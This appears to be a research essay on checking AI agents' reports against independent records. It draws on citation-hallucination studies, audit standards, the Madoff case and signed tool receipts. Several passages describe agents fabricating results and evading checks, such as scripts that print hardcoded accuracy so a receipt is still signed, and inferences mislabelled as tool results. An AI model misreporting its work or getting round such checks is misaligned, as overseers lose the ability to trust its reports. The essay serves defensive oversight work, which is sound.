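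*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises how Topaz and colleagues used identifiers to look for fabricated references. The biomedical papers contained 125.6 million references, of which about 97.1 million had a DOI or a PubMed ID, the number that a US database gives to medical articles. Software looked up each identifier and compared the record it found with the reference. A mismatch could be a copying error, for example if a reference to a paper on sleep in night nurses had the DOI of a paper on kidney stones, so the software also searched for the title in four catalogues. A reference counted as fabricated only if it failed both tests and further filters and manual checks did not rule it out. One paper in 2,828 had such a reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026.

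Zhao and colleagues checked the titles of 111 million references from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from a sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. A first search matched 95.1% of the titles. A language model then removed references to sources such as news articles and repaired titles that software had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched for these in Google Scholar.

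Some references failed this procedure before ChatGPT, because catalogues have gaps and software misreads titles. The failure rate was fairly steady until late 2022 and then rose. Zhao and colleagues count only the increase above the earlier rate, which by August 2025 was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Their data end that month, so the annual total assumes that the trend continued to December.

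Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 hallucinated references in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found there in 38 months. Most of the gap probably comes from what each team could count. An invented work has no DOI of its own, so it enters the *Lancet* sample only if the reference has a made-up or borrowed number. The 28.5 million references without an identifier, which would be expected to contain most of the invented works, were never checked in this way. Zhao's estimate could be too high, since it includes anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022. However, the rise in unmatched titles was larger in arXiv fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), which suggests that language models caused much of it.

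Zhao's method estimates the total number of hallucinated references, but it can't show whether a particular reference is hallucinated. Suppose 600 in every 100,000 references went unmatched before language models and 1,000 do now. The excess is 400, but the method can't identify which 400. Each unmatched reference has a 40% chance of being hallucinated, and someone who made an accusation over each one would be wrong 600 times. Zhao and colleagues give every unmatched reference from the same period the same probability in their statistical models, and they state that they do not classify individual references.

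An overseer could use the same method on agents. If the share of unmatched references doubled after a model update, the overseer would have good reason to investigate the update, but wouldn't know which reports to withdraw. The method would also require a baseline from a time when the agents' references were known to be genuine, or at least from a set that someone had checked by hand.

The *Lancet* method can identify particular papers but can't show who invented the reference. Badalova and Mayr mention paper mills (businesses that sell ready-made papers) and deliberate manipulation as possible explanations other than a language model's error.

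### From flagged references to confirmed ones

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked individual references by hand. They studied 17,842 papers, containing about 742,000 references, from six conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and its regional branches in 2024 and 2025. To keep the work manageable, they limited their software to references that mentioned an ACL conference or arXiv, which have reliable catalogues. The software flagged a reference if no title in the catalogues was at least 90% similar to the reference's title, measured by the number of characters that would have to change.

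The software flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The researchers then searched for the flagged works themselves, and stopped at the first one in each paper that they judged not to exist. They confirmed 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Nine out of ten flagged papers were therefore false alarms, but the share depended heavily on how many flags a paper had:

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed invention | Share |
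|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| 4 | 28 | 17 | 61% |
| 5 to 8 | 39 | 32 | 82% |
| 9 or more | 10 | 10 | 100% |

More flags give more chances to find an invented citation, but that explains only part of the increase. If each flag had an independent 5% chance of being right, about 20% of the papers with four flags would contain an invented citation, and the real share was three times that. Sakai and colleagues explain that software errors seldom happen several times in one paper. Invented citations evidently do so more often. This is encouraging for comparing records in general, because several weak signs from one source add up to a strong one. But 199 of the 295 confirmed papers had only one or two flags, so an overseer who investigated only papers with three or more would miss two thirds of the confirmed cases.

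*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, due to appear at a conference in February 2027), a study of computing education papers, shows more clearly why false alarms occur. It examined 828 references whose titles matched a record in the digital library of the ACM, a computing society, but whose authors seemed not to. In the largest group, 229 references, the printed paper was correct and the library's data were garbled. For example, "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar". Another 188 were acceptable variants, and 150 were committee reports, which people cite in many ways.

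Denny and colleagues then searched by hand for 464 references that were still suspicious, some from this group and some with titles that matched nothing. They required positive evidence of false information, not only a failure to find the work, and confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers. One reference gave pages 974 to 980 of a conference volume in which no paper begins on page 974. That is stronger evidence than a missing title, because a catalogue may lack a real paper, but two papers can't occupy the same pages of a printed volume.

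For citations, the third premise fails if it means that a mismatch with a catalogue shows fabrication. In both studies, roughly 90% or more of the individual candidates had another explanation or remained unproven. The premise is much more plausible for mismatches that remain after someone has read the printed reference and searched for the work.

### Five checking tools

Badalova and Mayr tested five automatic reference checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified each reference by hand; 33 were problematic and 71 were sound.

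| Tool | Problematic references found (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference, but it flagged half of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker, which comes from the same team as the ACL study, had the lowest false-positive rate but missed 15 of the 33 problematic references. HalRef flagged 73% of the problematic references and 75% of the sound ones, so its flags did not help distinguish the two on this test. That may be partly because its developer designed it for papers in ACL's format.

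Badalova and Mayr blame the errors on misread PDFs, incomplete catalogues and limits on how often a program may query the catalogues. An overseer would avoid the first problem if agents submitted their references as structured data instead of formatted text.

The test is small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one document. "Problematic" also covered faults such as a wrong DOI or an outdated publication status, so the test doesn't measure only the detection of invented works. Nearly a third of the references in the test were problematic, but in ordinary papers perhaps one reference in 300 is invented. A tool with these false-positive rates would be wrong almost every time it flagged a reference in those papers.

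### References assembled from real parts

Only 13 of the 30 inventions that Denny and colleagues confirmed were entirely made up. The other 17 combined a real title with false details, and in every case at least some of the authors were false. One cited a well-known paper on AI code generation, "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", with the correct conference and DOI. It named three prominent researchers as the authors, none of whom had worked on the paper. (The share of hybrids may be lower elsewhere. Denny and colleagues looked for false authors among all references that matched an ACM record, but looked for missing titles only among references to computing education venues.)

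This DOI leads to a real paper with a matching title. Zhao and colleagues would count the reference as valid, because their method checks only the title. The *Lancet* method would also pass it, since the title is in the catalogues. Whether the reference is a fabrication depends on what the overseer wants to know. The work exists and a reader could find it, but no catalogue or search tool returned those three authors.

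Other hybrids are harder to trace. An April 2026 feature in *Nature* describes a reference whose title resembled that of a preprint that a researcher named Cabanac had posted in 2021. The reference listed the journal as *Nature*, where the work had never appeared, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint (Nature, 2026).

Tools pass such references because of how they add up the evidence. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe a checker that finds the closest real paper and scores the similarity of the title (s_t), authors (s_a) and journal (s_j) from 0 to 100. The total is

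S = 0.60 s_t + 0.25 s_a + 0.15 s_j.

The checker marks a reference "verified" if it scores 80 or more, "partial" from 60 to 79 and "likely hallucinated" below 60. A reference with a real title, the right journal and no correct author scores 60 + 0 + 15 = 75, so it is marked "partial". If one of three authors is correct, s_a is 33.3 and the total rises to 83.3, so the reference is marked "verified". Seven of Denny's 17 hybrids had at least one correct author.

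Missing fields make this worse. If the software can't read the authors or the journal, it uses the title score in place of the missing score. A citation with a real title and nothing else therefore scores 100.

Neralla and colleagues tried the checker on 100 references that the company GPTZero had confirmed as hallucinated in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. It marked 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial and six as verified. The average title score was 62, while the average author score was only 8. Mismatched author names therefore exposed most of the fabrications, yet the formula gives the title more than twice as much weight as the authors. When models borrow real titles, a matching title should count for less. The test included no genuine references, so it could not measure the false-positive rate, and a program that flagged everything would have scored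 100%.

A stricter rule would reject any reference with the wrong authors. It would also reject many honest mistakes, because most of the author errors in Denny's study were omissions, such as a name missing from the middle of a list. A better rule, which nobody seems to have tested, might allow missing names and reject only references with added ones. People who shorten a list leave authors out, but they have no reason to add someone who didn't write the paper.

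Developers can also prevent hybrids. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Tay (2025) describes a design in which the model writes only an identifier after each claim. An ordinary program checks that the identifier belongs to a document the search returned, then inserts the full reference from the database. Because the model never writes authors' names, it can't get them wrong. It can still cite a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't support, an error that Zhao and colleagues consider more common and harder to detect.

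### When the same invented work appears twice

The checks so far compare one reference with a catalogue. An overseer with many reports could also compare their references with one another, and might suspect fabrication when two reports cite the same non-existent work.

In December 2025, Ben Williamson, who edits an education journal, read a submission that cited a nonexistent 2021 paper by Williamson called "Education governance and datafication". *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Williamson, 2026) reports that a search for the title found a second version, which listed Nelli Piattoeva as a co-author, was dated 2022 and named a different journal. Williamson and Piattoeva had written together, but they had not written this paper.

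Spennemann (2026) then found 137 papers that cited the phantom and compared their versions of the reference. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models*, an editors' summary of the study, describes the versions as combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Nearly 30% of the references duplicated another one. Spennemann also had a chatbot write ten essays on the subject. Of their references, 9.2% were hallucinated, and one was identical to the most common version of the phantom.

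Spennemann chose a phantom that was already known to recur, so the 30% doesn't measure how often models repeat fabricated citations in general. We also can't tell from it how the duplicates arose. Different people may have asked similar chatbots similar questions and got the same answer. Some may have copied the reference from an earlier paper. A chatbot with web search may also have found the phantom in somebody's bibliography and repeated it.

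The year, volume and page numbers can help show whether a false reference was copied or generated again. Someone who copies a reference usually copies these details too, whereas a model that generates it again tends to change them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites an early study in which ChatGPT, given the same prompt again, repeated its invented titles with different years and different false PubMed IDs. The varied versions of Williamson's phantom therefore look more like repeated invention, while the exact duplicates could be either invented again or copied. Copying is common enough to explain many of the duplicates. In a survey of 97 researchers reported by Tay, 41.5% pasted ready-made bibliography entries without checking them.

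If the overseer doesn't know whether a work exists, repeated citation across runs or models is evidence that it does. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models, none with web search, for references in four fields, ran the prompts three times, and looked up the 69,557 references they gave. About 58% matched a real work. Of the works that a model gave in at least two of the three runs, 88.9% were real, as were 95.6% of the works that at least three models cited. This is because models, like people, keep citing the same famous papers.

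These figures are approximate. A model with web search found that eight of 75 references Naser had classified as hallucinated were real. Naser's scoring can also miss fabricated references. It gives 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and 80 points are enough to confirm a reference, so a reference with a real title, the right year and entirely false authors just passes.

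The second premise's claim that repetition is suspicious is therefore mostly wrong for citations. The overseer should expect two honest agents to cite the same paper, and a reference that only one agent gives is more likely to be invented than one that both give. But up to one in nine of the repeated works in Naser's data was invented, so an overseer who took agreement as proof that a work exists would accept the invented works that are repeated most often.

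Those are also the most likely to get into the catalogues. Information Matters explains that Google Scholar lists works it knows only from other papers' bibliographies. Sakai and colleagues found an entry there for a nonexistent paper on attacking language models, supposedly from ACL 2024, that at least two papers cite. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024. Their own audit could have missed some of them, because it accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, and it might well have accepted Williamson's phantom reference.

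A hundred bibliographies that mention a paper may all trace back to one chatbot's answer, so together they count as one piece of evidence at most. To avoid being misled, an overseer can accept only the paper itself or the publisher's record of it as proof that it exists.

### Asking the model again

*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun, Mackey and Kalai, 2023) proposes a way to check references without a catalogue. The checker gives the model a title it produced earlier and asks, in several separate conversations, who wrote the paper. A model that learned about a real paper in training should name the same people each time. If it made up the title, it also has to make up the authors, so the lists will probably differ. Neralla and colleagues note that the method needs no access to the model's internals.

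Asking for the authors was sensible, since authors later turned out to be the field that models most often get wrong. But a consistent answer shows only that the model consistently associates a title with certain names. Williamson does write about education governance, so a model could easily name Williamson every time, even if the paper does not exist.

Naser's method of repeating prompts derives from this method but compares whole references, not just authors. Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of a reference. Given one real and one hallucinated reference, it ranks them correctly about 88% of the time, and 83% of the time when the references come from a model whose output it was not trained on. These rankings could help an overseer decide which references to look up first, but most recent tools search the catalogues, which is more reliable when a catalogue exists.

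Repeated questioning would be of little use for other tool outputs because it tests what a model learned in training, and no model's training data includes the accuracy of yesterday's seed 3 run. The agent would have no information about the run in a new conversation, and could simply repeat its own false figure if asked again in the old one.

### What ACL and arXiv did to authors

Two organisations have punished authors for invented references, or announced that they will. During the final checks for its 2026 conference, ACL found more than 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent literature, and rejected them. The ACL (2026) statement explains that an automated system flagged possible problems and that senior organisers then reviewed every flagged citation. It does not name the system. (One of the four chairs who signed it, David Jurgens, developed HalRef, the tool that flagged 53 of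 71 sound references in Badalova and Mayr's test. If the organisers used something similar, the human review was indispensable.)

The statement treats the references as a breach of publication ethics "whether human-authored or LLM-generated", so the organisers did not have to decide who or what had invented each one, which none of the methods above can determine. The statement mentions no appeal, and an update says only that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

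Sakai and colleagues had argued for the opposite policy. They said an invented reference should not lead to an immediate penalty, because an author may have taken it from Google Scholar in good faith, and that organisers should give authors checking tools and ask for corrections. Their paper appeared in the proceedings of the same 2026 conference, edited by the same four chairs. ACL would presumably reply that an author who had tried to open the cited paper would have noticed that it didn't exist. That is a fair reason to expect authors to check their references, but it doesn't justify treating an author who failed to check as someone who made the reference up.

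In May 2026, the preprint server arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model wrote. FlowingData (2026) reproduces the announcement by Thomas Dietterich, the chair of arXiv's computer science section. After the ban, arXiv will accept their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted them. Dietterich's examples of such evidence, quoted by 404 Media, include hallucinated references and leftover remarks by the model, such as a note that the data in a table are only illustrative. The Next Web reports that a section chair must confirm each ban and that authors can appeal.

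An invented reference in an agent's report is a reason to check the rest of the report, but not yet a reason to discard it. Dietterich's reason for the ban is that one such lapse "means we can't trust anything in the paper". Zhao's data offer some support for this, since manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of hallucinated references of those they accepted, although the moderators do not systematically check references. But Zhao and colleagues also found that most affected papers contain only a few hallucinated references among many real ones, and nobody in these studies tested whether the results in such papers are less accurate.

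It is also unclear how many authors the ban will reach. Critics in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* doubt that arXiv can enforce it. arXiv relies on a detection algorithm and complaints from readers (CERN Courier, 2026). Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references in submissions got past moderators before the ban. Among the preprints they followed to publication, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the journal versions.

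## Records the agent cannot write

A publisher's record is good evidence that a cited paper exists, because the person citing the paper can't edit that record. The fourth premise is that an overseer can also compare an agent's logs and measurements with records the agent can't write to.

Agents write much of the record of their own work. Suppose an honest agent's report matches its results file 98% of the time, and copying errors explain the rest. An agent that makes up a figure and writes it in both places will have matching records about as often, so a match is no evidence that the figure is genuine. But if the harness writes the results file, an invented figure will match it only by luck, say 5% of the time. A match then multiplies the odds that the figure is genuine by about 20 (98 divided by 5).

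A third or fourth record by the same agent doesn't change this. The overseer learns almost nothing when one agent's records agree, but conflicts between them are still worth looking for, because a careless fabricator may leave some, as in the spreadsheets that Carlisle examined.

### How auditors rank evidence

Auditors also have to rely on records that mostly come from the company they are checking. Their standards rank evidence by who produced it and how it reached the auditor. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for audits of listed companies in the United States. Under its *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and originals are more reliable than copies. The company's own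 records are more reliable if it has effective controls over them, such as limits on who can change an entry. Collecting more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality.

The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes a British version of the international standard. *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025) has a similar ranking and adds that written evidence is more reliable than oral evidence. It also allows for exceptions, since an outside source may be independent but know too little to be reliable.

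How a record reaches the overseer matters because someone can alter it on the way. If a company downloads its bank statement and emails it to the auditor, an employee could change the balance first. A new paragraph in AS 1105 requires auditors to find out where such electronic records came from and how the company handled them. Auditors must then either test the records for changes or test the company's controls over them. The requirement applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). An overseer should be equally careful with a log that the harness wrote but the agent passed on.

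Direct confirmation avoids the problem because the auditor asks the bank for the balance and the bank replies straight to the auditor. The auditor has to find the bank's address independently, because a dishonest company could supply an accomplice's. For physical goods, auditors can inspect the stock and watch the company's staff count it. The FRC points out that inspecting goods shows that they exist but not necessarily that the company owns them. Watching a count provides evidence only about that moment, and people may behave differently when an auditor is there.

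The international standard may soon become stricter. The IAASB (2026), which writes it, proposed a revision in August 2026. According to the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by the Australian standards board, auditors would have to evaluate the reliability of information, whereas now they only have to consider it. The IAASB would also delete a phrase about "accepting records and documents as genuine" from a related standard, though auditors would still not have to consider the authenticity of every document. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets the end of 2027 as the target for the final text.

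### One invented purchase

When a company buys goods, the purchasing department usually writes an order, the warehouse writes a delivery note for what arrived, and the supplier sends an invoice. In a three-way match, the accounts department pays only if the order and the delivery note show the same goods and the invoice charges the agreed price for them.

Suppose a purchasing clerk sets up a sham company, writes a fake order to it for 50 laptops at $900 each, and sends an invoice for $45,000 in its name. No laptops arrive, so the warehouse writes no delivery note, and without one the accounts department doesn't pay.

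The match stops this fraud because the clerk controls only two of the three documents. If the clerk can also log in to the warehouse's system, all three will show 50 laptops. The company will pay, and the documents will still agree if anyone compares them later.

An auditor then needs evidence from outside the three documents, but not every outside source would help. The bank would truthfully confirm that $45,000 left the account. The clerk runs the supplier, so it would confirm the sale. A count would show that 50 laptops were missing, but theft could also explain that. If the clerk had invented a consulting contract instead, there would be nothing to count, so the auditor might have to check whether the supplier was a real business.

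The auditor's starting point also affects what they can find. An auditor can find invented purchases by starting from the invoices and looking for a delivery behind each one. To find debts that a company left out of its accounts, the FRC suggests starting from records such as delivery notes that match no invoice. Similarly, an overseer can find invented results by starting from an agent's report and looking for the tool call behind each result. Starting from the tool calls would instead reveal results that the agent didn't report, such as failed runs.

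### Madoff and the custodian's records

Bernard Madoff's fraud is the best-known case of this problem. His firm claimed to trade shares and options for its clients, but the trades were fictitious, and it paid withdrawals with money from other clients. The firm was also supposed to be holding the shares, and it issued both the trade confirmations and the account statements, so a client who checked one against the other was comparing two records written by the firm.

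The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, received six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008 but never uncovered the fraud. After Madoff confessed in December 2008, consultants for the SEC's Inspector General compared the firm's records with outside ones. The Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) reports that, according to the confirmations, one fund held 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies on 26 January 2005. The Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps central records of the shares each firm holds, had only 90,200 of them under Madoff's firm. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that a statement for the end of that month showed $2.5 billion of shares when the firm held less than $18 million.

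The trading volumes were impossible too. Statements for two other funds showed trades in 1,643,600 Oracle shares on 14 March 2005, but the firm had reported only about 136,850 to the NASDAQ stock market. Its total should have been larger than these two clients' trades. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), the Inspector General's statement to the Senate, describes an email that the SEC found at another investment firm in 2004. The email explained that the options exchanges had too little volume for Madoff's trades, and that nobody could plausibly have been on the other side of so many private trades.

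SEC staff had several chances to check Madoff's claims against outside records:

- In 1992, they wanted DTC's records but got them from Madoff instead of from DTC.
- In December 2003, they drafted a letter asking a securities regulator, the NASD, for trading data. They never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review.
- In May 2005, Barclays, which Madoff had named as the bank that cleared the trades, replied that a recently opened Madoff account showed no trading. The reply also mentioned an affiliate in London, which the examiners never contacted.
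- In an investigation that began in 2006, the NASD told them that Madoff had held no options on the date they asked about. They did nothing further.

Madoff also gave investigators the firm's DTC account number in 2006 and expected them to call DTC the following Monday. "I thought it was the end, game over," he said later, as quoted in the ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*.

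The examiners noticed contradictions. Madoff first claimed to have no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". But they mostly asked him to explain and accepted his answers. Similarly, an overseer who asks an agent to explain a discrepancy gets another record written by that agent. The failed examinations even helped Madoff, who mentioned them to reassure hesitant investors.

A call to DTC might not have settled the matter immediately. Madoff said that many trades took place in Europe before the American markets opened, and American records would not have included those. The consultants, who already knew of the fraud when they wrote, considered this implausible because so few American shares traded in Europe at those hours. To be sure, the examiners would still have had to ask European institutions. Clients and their auditors could not have made the volume comparison, because only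 regulators and market institutions had access to the data. An overseer of an AI agent may likewise know which outside record would expose the agent but have no access to it.

### Signed receipts for tool calls

An overseer who controls the harness can create an independent record of every tool call. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a harness that signs a receipt for each call.

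1. The model requests an email search. The harness runs it.
2. The harness writes a receipt with an ID number, the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the search terms and the raw results. The receipt also contains the number of results and facts that ordinary software extracts from them, such as the senders' names.
3. The harness uses a secret key to compute a signature, a short code that nobody can feasibly produce without the key.
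4. The model receives the emails and the receipt's ID number, but not the key or the full receipt.
5. The model writes its answer. It labels each claim, for example as a tool's result or as its own inference, and adds the ID number of the supporting receipt.
6. A program looks up the receipt, checks the signature and compares the claim with the recorded count and facts.

If the model reports five emails when the recorded count is three, the program finds the mismatch. If the model describes a search that never took place, the program finds no receipt with a matching ID number. It can detect both errors even if the model leaves out the labels.

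Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature, but the published formula covers only the ID number, the tool's name, the time and the two hashes. Someone with access to the stored receipts could therefore change the count from three to five without invalidating the signature. An overseer who keeps the raw results can detect this by checking them against the signed hash and counting again. The same key makes and checks signatures, so an outside customer who could check the receipts could also forge them. With a public-key signature, the customer could check receipts without being able to make them, but would still have to trust the company that runs the harness.

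Basu tested the system on 1,800 synthetic scenarios in four languages, of which 1,200 contained an inserted error and 600 were clean. The system reportedly detected 91% of the errors and flagged 4% of the clean scenarios. Asking the model the same question twice and flagging any differences detected 45% and flagged 12%. The results by type of error were:

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never took place | 94.2% |
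| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a tool's result | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

These figures are inconsistent. There were 200 errors of each type, so the overall rate should be the average of the six rates, about 87%. The six rates also fail the GRIM test, because any percentage of 200 scenarios must end in .0 or .5 and none of them do. Basu may have counted something other than scenarios, which could explain both problems, but the paper doesn't describe this. The results are best treated as approximate.

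Basu acknowledges that inserted errors may differ from natural ones. Models supplied the labels in only 85% to 92% of answers, and the system treats an unlabelled answer as having no support. A model that labelled all its inferences as tool results could evade that part of the check. The system also can't detect faulty reasoning, some misleading paraphrases, or wrong data returned by a tool. Anyone who stole the key could forge receipts.

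An agent that can run code can also get around receipts by writing and running a script that prints "accuracy 81.5%". The harness then signs an accurate receipt, since the script did run and print 81.5%. The agents that Qiu and colleagues tested did something similar when they bypassed a simulation and plotted hardcoded curves. A receipt makes a tool output independent of the agent only if the agent couldn't choose what the tool would return. For a training run, the overseer could keep the script and data where the agent can't edit them, and have the harness record a hash of both.

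### When someone else's agent did the work

Receipts are useless if a contractor's agent did the work in a harness that the overseer doesn't control, but the overseer can still repeat parts of the work. Basu suggests fetching every web page that the agent cites, rerunning calculations, and looking up important facts in a second source. This adds 200 to 500 milliseconds, compared with under 15 for checking receipts.

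Invented sources have the lowest rate in Basu's test, 78.4%, because checking them depends on fetching pages again. A website may limit automated visits, block visitors from some countries, or have changed since the agent read it. A successful fetch shows that the page exists and what it contains now, but not whether the agent opened it.

Rerunning a calculation is stronger evidence, but if the agent's script prints a hardcoded 81.5%, running it again will give the same number. The overseer has to read the script first or write a new one that starts from the raw data. Training runs and live tools, unlike the simulated tools in Gurram's study, may also return a different result the second time.

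If the agent was supposed to change something, the overseer can inspect the final state. If an agent claims to have created a pull request but the project's website doesn't list it, the claim is false. However, a final state that matches the agent's report doesn't prove that the agent did the work. Suppose an agent reports that it refunded 12 orders, and the shop's database contains 12 refunds. Someone else may have made them, or they may have been there before the agent started, so the overseer also needs a copy of the database from before the work. If the agent could edit the database, it may have added 12 rows without returning any money, so the payment company's statement would be a better record.

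### Testing claims against evidence the tools cannot influence

Independent sources can be wrong too. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, tested how well a language model chooses which sources to rely on when some are corrupted. The model's task was like an overseer's, but it judged reports from security software rather than from other agents.

Four programs classified records of network traffic as normal or as an attack, and three of them also named the type of attack. Zhang replaced the outputs of one, two or three programs with the same wrong answer. When one output was corrupted, the accuracy of two small models fell to between 50% and 72%. They seldom adopted the wrong answer but often declined to answer, which counted as an error. When models declined to answer on corrupted outputs, 94% of their explanations cited conflict between the programs, even when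 three of the four agreed.

Zhang's remedy first takes a vote among the programs, ignoring their reported confidence because a corrupted program can report any value. A separate check then compares raw measurements of the traffic with labelled examples. If a record is closer to known port scans (searches for a way into a computer) than to any other kind of traffic, the check supports "port scan". The corrupted programs can't influence this check because it doesn't use their outputs. If the programs disagree too much, or the check contradicts the vote, the model is given the check's result and chooses between the leading candidates. In another version, a fixed rule makes this choice.

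For one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, and for methods without a model, the accuracies were:

| Method | One program corrupted | Two corrupted | Three corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the check | 64–72% | 29–34% | 7–8% |
| Weighted vote, with the check as a fifth voter | 100% | 86–87% | 53–54% |
| Model with the check | 100% | 91–92% | 87–88% |
| Fixed rule with the check | 100% | 100% | 80–83% |
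| Check alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The check was never wrong in this test, so an investigator would have done best to ignore the four programs. Real overseers will rarely have a perfect check, so Zhang mislabelled between 5% and 30% of the reference examples, which reduced the accuracy of the check alone to between 90% and 59%. When no program or only one was corrupted, Zhang's method made nearly the same errors as the check, even overruling four correct programs. Treating the check as a fifth voter was much more accurate, at 98% or higher. With three programs corrupted, Zhang's method was more accurate than the vote, and was right in 52% to 81% of cases compared with 7% to 27%.

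The better method therefore depends on how many sources are corrupted, which an overseer usually won't know. In Zhang's words, verification "moves trust to the check". An overseer can at least measure how often a check is wrong before relying on it, for example by testing it on tool calls with known results.

The check was also only partly independent, because it read the same traffic as the programs. An attacker who disguised that traffic could have fooled all of them. An overseer who reruns a calculation on a data file that the agent supplied has the same problem. Zhang used small open models, one laboratory dataset from 2017, and corruption that didn't adapt to the check, so the percentages may not hold for current models or real attacks.

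### Copies of one model as witnesses

Zhang's corrupted programs all gave the same wrong answer, which is the hardest case for any vote. Copies of one model could come close to this, because they have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n copies each judge whether a result is genuine, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ. Averaging their verdicts reduces random error only as much as averaging

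n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent verdicts would. If ρ is 0.5, ten copies are worth 1.8 independent witnesses, and no number of copies is worth more than two. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and the real figure presumably varies by task. Using different models should lower it, but not to zero, since different models sometimes invent the same reference.

Judging each agent's reliability by how often it agrees with the others would be worse. Zhang tried a statistical method that does this for the four programs. When the same two programs stayed corrupted in the same way, the method rated them as almost perfectly reliable. An overseer who scored agents this way could trust the most widely copied model the most, whether or not it was right.

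Copies are more useful if they repeat the work, because a second copy that only reads the first one's report has no new information about seed 3. If it runs seed 3 itself, in a harness that logs the result, the overseer gets a new measurement that is independent because the harness recorded it. The overseer can also use the log to tell whether the second copy made up its own result.

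## What false alarms cost

Even a check against independent records will flag some honest reports. In Basu's test, signed receipts exposed 91% of the inserted errors but also flagged 4% of the clean scenarios. The fifth premise is that an overseer can tolerate such false alarms. Whether this is true depends on how rare fabrication is and what the overseer does with a flagged report.

### How often a flag is right

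Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 reports contain a fabrication, and a check has the same error rates as Basu's receipts. It flags 910 of the fabricated reports and 3,960 of the 99,000 honest ones, so only about 19% of its 4,870 flags are correct.

More generally, let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The check rightly flags a share br of all reports and wrongly flags a share (1 − b)f, so the precision of a flag is

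br / (br + (1 − b)f).

A flag multiplies the odds of fabrication by r/f, which is 22.75 here. With a base rate of 1%, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 23 to 99. A flag from a second check with the same error rates multiplies the odds by 22.75 again, if the two checks make independent errors.

| Base rate | Flags per 100,000 reports | Precision after one check | Precision after two independent checks |
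|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,087 | 2% | 34% |
| 1% | 4,870 | 19% | 84% |
| 10% | 12,700 | 72% | 98% |

The second check lowers recall to 83%, because a fabricated report now has to fail both checks to be flagged. It helps much less if the two checks share a weakness. For example, if both misread the same time zone, many honest reports will fail both. If 1% of reports are fabricated and half of the first check's false alarms also fail the second, precision is only 29%.

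Tests of such checks usually make flags look much more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. Two thirds of Basu's scenarios contained an error, so about 98% of the flags in that test were right. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmarks set the base rate far above any real one, so a high F1 is a poor guide to how a monitor will behave in use. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict from an agent's early steps that it will do something unethical, half of the cases are unethical. The small model Qwen3-0.6B got an F1 of 66.7% in all five subject areas, which is the score for flagging everything. If only 1% of the cases were unethical, flagging everything would score 2%.

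An overseer may not know the base rate even roughly. About 94% of flags would be right at a base rate of 42.5%, the highest Gurram found, but only 4% would be right at 0.18%, the rate of clear-cut misreporting Anthropic found in training for Mythos 5.1. Sorting reports by whether they have a tool call behind them may help. Across Gurram's 13 models, the fabrication rate closely followed the share of traces without a tool call (a rank correlation of 0.88), so a flag on a report without one probably deserves more weight.

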